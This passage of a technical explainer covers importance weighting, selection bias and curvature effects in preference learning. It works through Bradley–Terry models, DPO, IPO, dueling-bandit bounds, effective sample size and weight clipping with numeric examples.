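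One study trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. Training on SHP, which had much higher connectivity to the test data, gave 78.4%. Training on UltraFeedback's own pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%; these pairs had lower connectivity than SHP's but larger score gaps. I would not conclude much from four datasets that differ in many ways, especially as PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and gave slightly higher accuracy. The test labels also came from another reward model rather than from people.

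### Why weights can fade in large networks

Even when weights are needed, they may stop working during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The weights also lost their effect in a language model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, although this took over 100 passes, when three or four are typical.

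Example weights matter when a model can reduce its errors on some examples only by increasing them on others. A network that can fit every training label has no such tradeoff. Further training with the logistic loss moves its outputs further apart, and in simple linear networks the boundary between the classes converges to the position farthest from the nearest examples. That position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

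The effect of weights could also fade in a reward model if each pair has one label and the network can score every winner above its loser. Conflicting labels on the same pair would prevent a perfect fit, and so would stopping early. A reward model trained for only one or two passes through the comparisons may never reach the stage where the effect fades. This is an inference from Byrd and Lipton's work on image and text classification, which weighted classes rather than comparison pairs.

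In experiments, a penalty on large parameters preserved some of the effect of reweighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. Removing examples from one class also had a lasting effect. Drawing some examples more often is different, because the network still trains on the same set of examples and can fit them all.

Later work mostly explains the finding and narrows it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theory of how the effect of the weights fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reaches the same conclusion as the original experiments. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes results in which weights still affect how well a network generalises if training stops after finitely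 many steps.

The influence of weights also depends on the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights keep their influence, even in models that fit every label, if the loss falls off polynomially instead of exponentially. For certain linear models trained with a polynomial loss of degree m, *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that a weight of Q acts like a label that is Q^(1/(m+2)) times as large. For m = 2, the tenfold weight that pair 4 needs relative to pair 1 shrinks to a factor of 1.8. The logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model falls off exponentially, and if it is replaced, the fitted score gaps are no longer log-odds.

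*Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that re-estimate the weights during training perform well on large modern datasets. So weights can be useful in deep networks, but it's worth checking that they still change the predictions at the end of training.

### Weighting wines by how often customers see them

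*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* applies weights to the purchases of 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese online wine retailer. The items are categories of wine, defined by region, grape and price. The general model gives item j a utility for customer i of

u_ij = x_j·β_i + α_j + λ_i·f_j,

plus random noise. Here x_j holds the item's known attributes, α_j is its general appeal, and f_j holds hidden traits that the model infers from customers with similar purchases. β_i and λ_i are the customer's tastes for the attributes and the hidden traits. The part without the noise serves as a Bradley–Terry score.

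To correct for uneven exposure, the paper assumes that item j is visible with probability v_j, which depends on the item's attributes, and that a pair's propensity is v_j · v_k. It estimates the visibilities from how often each pair appears in the data and weights each pair by the inverse of its propensity. A pair whose items both have a visibility of 0.5 gets a weight of 4, while a pair whose items both have a visibility of 0.1 gets a weight of 100, so a fivefold difference in visibility becomes a 25-fold difference in weight. The paper then fits the preference model by maximising the weighted log-likelihood minus a penalty on large parameters.

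The training algorithm avoids computing with all the comparisons at once by drawing one at a time, with probability proportional to its weight, and taking an unweighted step. It first draws a pair of items, with probability proportional to the pair's weight times its number of comparisons, and then picks one of those comparisons at random. On average, the steps go in the same direction as they would with explicit weights. Rare pairs still cause noise, but they do so because their comparisons are drawn repeatedly, not because they produce large steps.

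The test was to predict which new categories customers would buy on held-out days. A list of ten recommendations from the full model contained 9.1% of a customer's new categories on average, and a list of the ten most popular categories contained 7.6%. When each method made a single recommendation, customers went on to buy 4.1% of the full model's recommendations and 3.0% of those based on popularity. Versions with only the known attributes or only the hidden traits did worse than the popularity list. But the paper doesn't report results for the full model without weights, so the improvement could come entirely from personalisation. Held-out purchases are also an awkward test of a correction for visibility, because customers can only buy what they see.

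The paper's method of constructing labels has a deeper problem. It counts wine j as preferred to wine k if the customer bought j and never bought k. A customer who bought both, or neither, produces no comparison. Whether a comparison enters the data therefore depends on the choices it is supposed to measure, and a wine the customer never saw can be labeled as less preferred.

Suppose customers like two wines equally, and half of the people who see each wine buy it. If 80% see the first and 20% independently see the second, 36% of customers buy only the first and 6% buy only the second. If each of these purchases is recorded as a win for the wine bought, the first wine wins 86% of the comparisons. Weighting the pair multiplies both wines' wins by the same number, so the first wine's share remains 86%.

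### Selection that depends on the label

Weights do work when selection depends on something the analyst has recorded. Suppose half of a platform's users are experts and half are novices. In pair 2, experts prefer the first answer 90% of the time and novices 50% of the time, so the overall μ is 0.70. If experts provide 80% of the labels, the first answer gets 82% of the votes. Weighting each expert's label by 0.5/0.8 and each novice's by 0.5/0.2 brings the estimate back to 0.70.

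The earlier example of skipping, in which half of the second answer's supporters didn't respond, also ended at 82%. The two cases can look identical in the labels, but the same remedy doesn't work for both. Let s₁ and s₀ be the response rates of people who would choose the first and second answers. Then

observed log-odds = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln(s₁/s₀).

In the skipping example, the extra term is ln 2, or 0.69. The right weight would be 1/s₁ for votes for the first answer and 1/s₀ for votes for the second, but the people who skipped left no labels, so we can't estimate s₀ from the votes alone. If people skip this way on all four pairs and we divide by each pair's true probability of getting a label, the estimated average preference converges to 0.84 instead of 0.74.

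Randomising the order of the answers helps in one special case, when skipping depends only on whether a person favours the answer on the left or the right. The extra term in the log-odds is then the same for every pair, so a Bradley–Terry model with a separate term for position absorbs it and the scores remain consistent. Epidemiologists rely on the same property of logistic models in case–control studies, where they select people by whether they are ill. If people instead skip when they would have to vote against a particular model, the extra term is added to that model's score.

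One can also model the skipping itself. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, describes a method that uses a logistic formula for the probability that a comparison is missing, chosen to make the model easier to fit. The estimates then depend on this assumption, which the observed votes can't fully test.

A platform that records skipped questions can at least calculate how much bias they could cause. If 100 people see pair 2, 70 vote for the first answer, 15 vote for the second and 15 skip, then between 70% and 85% of the group prefer the first answer. With the same pattern of skipping, the average preference across all four pairs lies between 0.74 and 0.87, before allowing for sampling error. Narrowing that range requires a higher response rate or a follow-up survey of the people who skipped.

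## How the logistic curve makes some pairs count more

Some comparisons can count more than others even if a platform shows every pair equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label on a close contest carries more information about the score gap than a label on a lopsided one because of the shape of the logistic curve. That shape reduces the influence of lopsided pairs when we fit a model, but increases it when we convert preference probabilities back into score gaps.

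### Slope and curvature for one pair

Let t = r₁ − r₂ be the score gap that a model currently assigns to a pair, so that σ(t) is its predicted preference probability. Maximum likelihood minimises the loss

ℓ(t) = −Z ln σ(t) − (1 − Z) ln(1 − σ(t)).

The slope of the logistic function is σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). Using this, the first and second derivatives of the loss are

ℓ′(t) = σ(t) − Z

ℓ″(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = σ′(t).

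The first derivative is the prediction minus the label. Its size is between 0 and 1, which limits how much one comparison can move the gap. The second derivative, the curvature, doesn't depend on the label. It is largest at even odds, where it equals 1/4, and shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1.

The table shows both for the four pairs, assuming the model's predictions are correct, and for a fifth pair with a gap of 5.

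| Pair | Gap t | μ | Gradient size if the favourite wins | Gradient size if the favourite loses | Curvature σ′ | Inverse 1/σ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 21 |
| Extra | 5.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 150 |

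At the true gap, the curvature is also the Fisher information of one label, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. With m labels on a pair, the estimated gap has variance of about 1/(mμ(1 − μ)). Some methods for choosing which pairs to label use this quantity.

Lopsided pairs carry less information about the gap than close pairs, even though their outcomes are easier to predict. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes close pairs as the difficult ones, because the variance of a label peaks at 1/4 when μ is 0.5 and falls towards zero as μ approaches 0 or 1. The probability μ is indeed harder to estimate for close pairs. With 100 labels each, its standard error is 0.050 for pair 1 and 0.022 for pair 4. But we convert an error in μ into an error in the gap by dividing by the slope of the curve,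 which gives standard errors for the gap of 0.20 for pair 1 and 0.46 for pair 4. Pair 4 would need 526 labels to match the precision that pair 1 gets from 100.

Nearly all of the information about a large gap comes from upsets. On pair 4, the favourite wins 95% of the time, and each win produces a gradient of size 0.05. The 5% of labels that go against the favourite account for 95% of the average squared gradient. If those few labels are mistakes, such as misclicks, the estimated gap will be badly wrong.

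Close pairs are the most informative about their own score gaps, but not always about a parameter that affects several gaps at once. In the grader example, where θ multiplied every gap x, a label carried information x²σ′. Pair 1 has x = 0, so its labels carry none, while pair 4 carries 0.41 per label, the most of the four. For a parameter that scales every gap, information per label rises until the gap reaches about 2.4.

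### The same factors in direct preference optimization

In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, retrace the derivation from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference policy π_ref. Usually π_ref is the model as it was before this stage of training, and it need not be the policy that wrote the compared answers. The best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

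r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, define

h = ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The score gap is then t = βh, and the DPO loss is −ln σ(βh). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents this as a simple classification loss that needs no reinforcement learning. The gradient is

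−β · σ(−βh) · [∇ln π(y_w|x) − ∇ln π(y_l|x)].

The bracketed term gives the direction that makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The factor σ(−βh) is the probability the model gives to the loser being preferred. At the start of training the policy equals π_ref, so h = 0 and the factor is ½ for every pair. It falls towards 0 on pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin and rises towards 1 on pairs it ranks wrongly by a wide margin.

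With the common choice β = 0.1, the factor changes slowly. If training makes the winner ten times as likely and the loser a tenth as likely, h is 4.6 and the factor drops only from 0.50 to 0.39. A gap of t = 5 requires h = 50, which, spread over two answers of 500 tokens each, is an average change in log-probability of only 0.05 per token.

The second derivative has two parts:

β²σ′(βh) · ∇h∇hᵀ − βσ(−βh) · ∇²h.

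The first part contains the curvature weight, as before. The second part comes from the network itself. It disappears if h is linear in the parameters, and it averages to zero over labels if the model's probabilities are correct. Neither condition holds in a large network whose probabilities are far from correct, so σ′ describes only part of the curvature that an optimiser encounters.

### A squared loss has no such weight

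Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ plays the role of β. The derivative with respect to h is 2(h − 1/(2τ)), and the second derivative is 2 for every pair, however lopsided. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, a study of training for several groups of people, gives a closed-form solution for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from normalisation. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows, IPO is then ordinary linear regression, with solution (1/2β)(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ**1**, where each row of X is the winner's features minus the loser's. The corresponding matrix for logistic regression contains μ(1 − μ) for each pair and changes as the fit changes.

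IPO uses a squared loss to reduce overfitting, because the Bradley–Terry model can match a pair's single label only with an infinite gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the squared loss discourages the policy's log-ratios from moving too far from the reference, which the minimiser of the DPO loss doesn't do. With τ = 0.1, the IPO target is h = 5. Above that target, the IPO gradient changes sign and lowers h, whereas DPO continues to raise it, with a factor of 0.38 at h = 5.

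*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out a drawback. Every pair gets the same target margin, so IPO exaggerates small differences in quality and dampens large ones. This is accurate when each pair has one label. If several people label a pair and disagree, the minimising value for that pair is

h = (2μ − 1)/(2τ).

IPO's targets for the four pairs are 0, 2, 3 and 4.5 with τ = 0.1, while DPO's are 0, 8.5, 13.9 and 29.4 with β = 0.1. If μ for pair 4 is 0.99 instead of 0.95, IPO's target rises from 4.5 to 4.9, and DPO's rises from 29 to 46. IPO's target is linear in the preference probability, so computing it doesn't require inverting the logistic curve, but IPO's margins are no longer Bradley–Terry rewards.

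A fixed margin can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO adds the margin to the reference policy's log-ratio. If the reference policy favours the loser by 8 on the log scale, a margin of 5 leaves the trained policy still favouring the loser by 3, even though the loss is zero.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats both methods as members of one family, in which any suitable convex function of the margin defines a loss. The curvature weight is the second derivative of that function. A third member, SLiC, uses a hinge. The formulas in *3D-Properties* (2024) show that the hinge part has a constant gradient with respect to the log-probability gap until the gap reaches a threshold, and zero gradient beyond it, so its curvature is zero everywhere except at the threshold.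 The choice of loss therefore partly determines how much a lopsided pair counts in training.

### Two studies of DPO training

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how noisy DPO gradients are. If the factor and the direction vary independently, the variance of their product is

(mean factor)² × (variance of the direction) + (variance of the factor) × (mean squared length of the direction).

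At the start of training every factor is ½, so all of the variance comes from the direction. The second term grows only as the gaps spread out.

The study trained a model on UltraFeedback for one epoch, recorded the gradient for each comparison, and averaged the results over five runs. It sorted the comparisons into a three-by-three grid by prompt complexity and pairwise distinguishability. Prompt complexity was measured by how much perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model) varied among ten sampled answers. Pairwise distinguishability was the difference between the two answers' quality scores. The variance of the gradient's length ranged from 1.82 × 10⁻⁴ in the cell labelled low on both measures to 9.85 × 10⁻⁴ in the cell labelled high on both, a factor of 5.4. The variance was about 2.7 to 3.2 times as large at high complexity as at low complexity, and about 1.7 to 2.0 times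 as large at high distinguishability as at low distinguishability.

The labels on that second axis could refer to raw scores or to the grid's ranks. A high raw score means a clear difference in quality, but a high rank means an unclear one. If the labels refer to ranks, close pairs had noisier gradients. If they refer to raw scores, lopsided pairs did, which would contradict the paper's explanation.

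The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so a given fluctuation in the gap changes the factor most there. Even so, a fluctuation of ±0.5 around zero moves the factor only between 0.38 and 0.62. This makes Li and colleagues' explanation incomplete too, because they argue that when two answers are similar in quality, the gap fluctuates around zero and the factor swings between values near 0 and 1. For the factor to swing that far, the gap would have to move by about 3 in each direction, and the model would no longer rate the answers as similar.

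Training on easy comparisons before difficult ones improved the results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, an 8-billion-parameter model won 41.2% of comparisons with the best fixed ordering and 35.2% with standard DPO. The same staged training with comparisons assigned to stages at random gave 34.5%, so the order mattered. Weighting training comparisons by their reward difference gave 36.5%. These results don't show that lower gradient variance caused the improvement.

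Guo and colleagues define a prompt's preference variance as the variance of the model's preference probability over pairs of answers it samples for that prompt. It is zero if the model scores all the answers equally, and it can't exceed 0.25. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. The proof splits the pairs into those with probabilities near ½, whose contributions to the gradient nearly cancel, and the rest, which must be uncommon if the variance is small.

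The gradient contributions cancel because the theorem draws both answers from the current policy and no label decides the winner. Actual DPO training uses labelled pairs. When it starts, the policy equals the reference, so every predicted probability is ½ and the preference variance is zero. The theorem then gives a gradient of zero, but a labelled pair still produces a gradient with a factor of ½. So the bound doesn't show that prompts with low preference variance produce small updates on labelled data.

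The experiments avoid this problem by using a separate reward model to score five sampled answers per prompt. The highest-scoring answer served as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. For each dataset, the study trained on the half of the prompts with the highest estimated variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in percent, against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

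| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest-variance half did best in all four cases, but each win rate has a standard error of one to two points, so several of the differences could be due to chance. The training loss also fell faster on the highest-variance half, but this is weak evidence because each run's loss was measured on its own prompts and clear preferences are easier to fit. The study didn't report gradient sizes.

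Choosing prompts by preference variance also beat choosing them by the largest reward difference. On HH-RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the unadjusted win rates were 40.9% and 38.9%. This may be partly because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. A reward gap of 10 gives hardly more preference variance than a gap of 5, so one extreme score can't dominate the selection.

In another test, the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave an unadjusted win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset. The 0.6-point difference is well within the noise, so using a tenth of the prompts worked about as well as using all of them. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but according to Li and colleagues, UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's quality scores.

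These results are consistent with the finding that close pairs carry the most information about their own gaps. Many labels on two equally good answers can show very precisely that the gap is zero, but knowing this doesn't help improve the policy.

### When the weight turns upside down

Fitting multiplies each pair's influence by σ′. Recovering a gap from a probability divides by σ′ instead, because the log-odds have slope 1/(μ(1 − μ)) as a function of μ. The inverse is

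1/σ′(t) = eᵗ + 2 + e⁻ᵗ,

which is 4 at even odds and about 150 at a gap of 5. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in μ changes the log-odds by about 0.004 for pair 1, 0.02 for pair 4 and 0.15 at a gap of 5.

The same inverse appears in Newton's method, a common way to fit logistic models, which divides the gradient by the curvature. For one label at the true gap, the step is 1/μ after a win and −1/(1 − μ) after a loss. On pair 4, a win raises the gap by 1.05 and a loss lowers it by 20. At a gap of 5, a loss lowers it by 149. The method sums gradients and curvatures over many comparisons before dividing, so a few lopsided pairs do little harm if close pairs share the same parameters. If a pair has its own parameter, no other pair adds to its small curvature.

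Confidence intervals also widen. With 100 labels, a conventional 95% interval for the gap extends about 0.39 on either side of the estimate for pair 1 and 0.90 for pair 4.

How much a lopsided pair counts depends on the task. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives lopsided pairs little curvature weight, so close pairs mostly determine the shared scores. Estimating the average log-odds over a fixed set of pairs requires giving each pair its full share of the average, including pairs whose gaps the data barely determine.

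### The constant κ in bandit theory

Research on dueling bandits summarises the worst case in a constant,

κ = the largest value of 1/σ′ over all pairs of options.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) considers rewards between −S and S. The largest possible gap is 2S, so κ grows roughly like e²ˢ. With S = 5, κ exceeds 22,000. Some papers, including the one by Di and colleagues, instead use κ for the smallest slope, which is the reciprocal of the κ used here.

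The aim in these problems is to keep regret low, where regret is the total reward lost over T rounds by comparing options other than the best one. Several earlier algorithms for rewards that are linear in d features have regret bounds proportional to κd√T. Their analyses apply the curve's smallest slope to every round, even though most rounds may involve much closer pairs.

The bound of Di and colleagues improves when labels have low variance, as they do on lopsided pairs. Its main formula does not show κ, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues write the bound out with κ multiplying the leading term. If every comparison were as lopsided as possible, the label variance would be about 1/κ, and the leading term would be dκ√(T/κ) = d√(κT). The lower variance would therefore reduce the factor of κ to √κ, which is still about 148 when S = 5.

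The new result confines κ to a part of the bound that grows at most logarithmically with T. For linear rewards, and leaving out logarithms, the regret is at most of order

d√(T/σ′(0)) + κd³, with σ′(0) = 1/4.

The slope at zero appears because a successful learner ends up comparing the best option with options nearly as good, and in such comparisons each option wins about half the time. The algorithm, GINOP, keeps every reward function that fits the past labels nearly as well as the best one. In each round it picks the pair with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards and an uncertainty bonus, which is the largest disagreement among these functions about the pair's reward gap. Comparing an option with itself earns no bonus, so the bonus favors pairs of different options.

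For linear rewards, the leading term matches a known lower bound apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. Their conclusion applies to very long runs. With d = 10 and S = 5, the term κd³ is about 22 million, and if we ignore the unknown constants, the leading term exceeds it only after about a trillion rounds. With S = 1, κ is 9.5 and the leading term exceeds κd³ after about 230,000 rounds.

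Actual performance may be much better than the bound. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, GINOP had lower regret than every competing method in two of the three settings. In the third, it had lower regret than all but one, an algorithm that also avoids the dependence on κ and performed about equally well.

The theorem depends on the learner choosing its own pairs and trying to find the best option. The learner can stop comparing options that lose badly and never needs to know exactly how bad they are. Someone who analyses a fixed dataset can't do this, and the average log-odds over the four pairs includes pair 4 even if its gap is hard to estimate.

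Another way to avoid a large κ is to assume that rewards lie in a narrow range. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. No gap then exceeds 1, no preference probability exceeds 0.73, and κ is at most 5.1. This assumption rules out pairs like 3 and 4.

The same assumption limits the importance ratios. Wu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for the RLHF objective has ratios to the reference policy between e^(−η) and e^η, where η corresponds to 1/β. The upper limit is about 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10, which corresponds to β = 0.1. These limits apply to optimal policies with bounded rewards, so they don't guarantee small weights for the policy a training run produces.

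### Multiplying the two weights

Take the average log-odds over the four pairs as the target, with each pair counting for p = 1/4. The simplest estimator computes each pair's share of wins, converts it to log-odds, and averages the four results. After n rounds, pair a has about nq(a) labels, so the large-sample variance of its log-odds is 1/(nq(a)σ′(a)). Adding up the four pairs gives

n · Var = Σₐ p(a)²/(q(a)σ′(a)).

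We can also write the estimation error as an average of weighted label errors. An error Z − μ on pair a has weight p/(qσ′), the product of the propensity weight p/q and the curvature weight 1/σ′. Debiased estimators of Bradley–Terry scores multiply the errors of a fitted model by the same weight.

| Pair | Propensity weight p/q | Curvature weight 1/σ′ | Product | Contribution to the variance | Share |
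|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 2.60 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 5.00 | 21.1 | 105.3 | 26.32 | 86.5% |
| Total | | | | 30.41 | 100% |

A label on pair 4 has about 53 times the weight of a label on pair 1, because pair 4 is rarer (a factor of 10) and more lopsided (a factor of 5.3). The variance depends on the square of the weight, but the label noise on pair 4 is small, which cancels one factor of 1/σ′. The variance is still about 30.4 per comparison, and 87% of it comes from pair 4, which people see in one round out of twenty.

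Either weight alone would raise the variance much less. If all four pairs were evenly matched and equally common, the variance would be 4. With the actual propensities but evenly matched pairs, it would be 8, and with the actual preferences but equal propensities, it would be 9. If these two increases simply multiplied, the combined variance would be about 18. The actual variance is higher because the rarest pair is also the most lopsided. If the platform reversed its propensities, showing pair 4 half the time and pair 1 in 5% of rounds, the variance would fall to 10.9.

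A correct model also reduces the variance. In the grader example, a single parameter scales all the score gaps, and the unweighted fit estimates the average log-odds with a variance of about 15 per comparison, half of 30.4. This estimate relies on the grader's score gaps being correct up to a common factor.

### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarise unequal weights by the effective sample size. If every observation has the same noise variance s², a weighted average with weights wᵢ has variance s²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An equally weighted average of m observations has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

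effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

When the weights average 1, this is the earlier rule of dividing n by their second moment. In the four-pair example, the effective sample size is 50% of n with propensity weights alone and about 14% with the product of both weights. At 14%, 10,000 comparisons count as roughly 1,400.

These percentages are useful as warnings but unreliable as estimates of precision. For the average log-odds, an effective sample size of 14% implies about seven times the variance of equal weights. The actual variance is only 3.4 times what equal propensities would give, because labels on pair 4 are less noisy than the formula assumes. For the average preference, an effective sample size of 50% implies twice the variance, but the inverse-propensity estimate has about six times the variance that a plain average would have with equal propensities. That estimate also varies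 with which pairs happen to come up, and the formula leaves out this noise.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses only the weights in the sample. Pair 4 has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 rounds. When it doesn't appear, its large weight is missing from the calculation, and the effective sample size typically rises from 50% to 79% with propensity weights and from 14% to 64% with both. The diagnostic therefore looks best when the sample has no data on the pair that matters most. An analyst who knows the propensities can guard against this by computing the expected weights over all pairs in the target, including those that haven't appeared.

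That check is harder for the curvature weight, because it depends on the unknown μ. If the estimate for pair 4 is 0.90, the weight is 11, and if it is 0.99, the weight is 101. The true weight is 21. The same few labels determine both the estimated gap and its apparent uncertainty. Even after 1,000 rounds, there is an 8% chance that the data include no loss by the favourite in pair 4. If the pair has appeared and the favourite has always won, the pair's estimated log-odds and curvature weight are both infinite.

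## Clipping and shrinking the weights

The simplest way to keep a few comparisons from dominating an estimate is to limit their weights. Clipping lowers every weight above a chosen cap to the cap. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias, and we can calculate both if the propensities are known.

### What a cap costs

Write w = p/q for the weight of a pair and U for the cap. The clipped estimate of the average preference is

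V̂ = (1/n) Σ min(w, U) · Z.

A pair with w above U should contribute pμ to the mean, but now it contributes only qUμ. Adding up these shortfalls gives

bias = −Σ p(a) μ(a) (1 − U/w(a)), summed over the pairs with w(a) > U.

*Double Clipping* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) proves the same formula for policies in general. When outcomes can't be negative, every term in the formula has the same sign, so clipping never raises the expected estimate. The variance per comparison is Σ q(a) min(w(a), U)² μ(a) minus the square of the mean after clipping.

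In the four-pair example, suppose we cap 1/q at 5. Since p is 1/4, this is a cap of 1.25 on p/q.

| Pair | Weight p/q | Clipped weight | Contribution to the mean | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 0.2375 | 0.059 |
| Total | | | 0.7375 | 0.509 |

Clipping reduces the variance per comparison from 1.19 to 0.21 but introduces a bias of −0.228. The mean squared error over n comparisons is 0.052 + 0.21/n with clipping and 1.19/n without it, so clipping gives the lower error only for 18 or fewer comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, a typical 95% interval around the clipped estimate is 0.48 to 0.54, far below the true value of 0.7375. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that truncation biases the estimated error as well as the estimate.

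The clipped estimate is even further from the truth than the plain average, which has an expected value of 0.6275. The clipped weights average 0.75 instead of 1, and the missing quarter counts as losses for model A. It also counts as losses for model B when B's win rate is estimated, giving a clipped estimate of 0.241 when the true rate is 0.2625. The two clipped estimates therefore add up to only 0.75.

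For comparison data, subtracting ½ from each label before weighting and adding it back at the end helps. The missing weight then counts as ties, and the expected estimate with the same cap rises to 0.634. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which the next section covers, is another way to handle the missing weight.

### A cap that rises with the sample

The bias from a fixed cap stays the same as comparisons accumulate, but the variance of the average shrinks, so the best cap grows with the sample size. For the four pairs, the cap on 1/q that minimises the mean squared error is about 8 with 10 comparisons, 17 with 100 and 19.6 with 1,000. The largest value of 1/q is 20, so a cap of 19.6 clips very little.

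The benefit of clipping also shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The best cap lowers the root mean squared error from 0.344 to 0.241 with 10 comparisons, but only from 0.109 to 0.102 with 100. In practice, an analyst can't find the best cap exactly, because doing so requires knowing the preference probabilities.

*New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) gives a general condition for the cap, which should grow without limit but more slowly than the number of observations. Under mild conditions, the bias and variance then both go to zero.

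For binary labels, the variance of the average is at most U/n, because the square of a weight clipped at U is at most U times the original weight. The variance therefore goes to zero if U grows more slowly than n. The bias also goes to zero if U grows without bound, because U eventually exceeds any given weight.

A common choice that meets this condition is a cap proportional to √n. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, credits it to a 2008 paper by Edward Ionides. If we set U = √n for the four pairs, the cap reaches pair 4's weight of 5 at 25 comparisons and clips nothing from then on. At 10 comparisons, the error is 0.259, fairly close to the lowest possible with a cap. The rule guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, and we still have to choose the constant in front of √n.

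### Several operations called clipping

Papers on preference training use the word "clipping" for operations that affect different comparisons.

| What is limited | What loses influence |
|---|---|
| The weight: min(w, U) | Answers that are much likelier under the target policy than under the logging policy |
| The propensity: π/max(π₀, τ) | Answers that the logging policy rarely wrote, even if the target policy rarely writes them either |
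| The advantage: kept between −M and M | Comparisons with extreme advantages, which still count with size M |
| The ratio in a PPO objective | Tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction |
| The length of the gradient | Every comparison in a batch whose total gradient is too long |

In the four-pair example, a floor of 0.2 on q has the same effect as a cap of 5 on 1/q. The two differ when the target probabilities vary. Suppose an answer has probability 0.001 under the target policy and 0.0005 under the logging policy. Its weight is 2, which is below most caps, but a floor of 0.01 on the logging probability reduces it to 0.1. A floor is a poor choice for long answers, because the probability of almost every 500-token answer would fall below it.

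Capping also affects training, because an answer with a weight above U contributes no gradient when the objective is the average of min(w, U)Z. Small changes to the policy leave its capped weight unchanged. Aouali points out that a floor on the propensity avoids this, since π remains in the numerator. But the floor gives all answers below it the same denominator, which discards information about how likely each one was. If the capped weight is instead a constant multiplying a separate loss, a comparison with a weight above U still contributes a gradient, scaled by U.

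PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. The advantage A says how much better an answer scored than expected, and w is now the ratio between the current policy and the one that wrote the answer. PPO maximises

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

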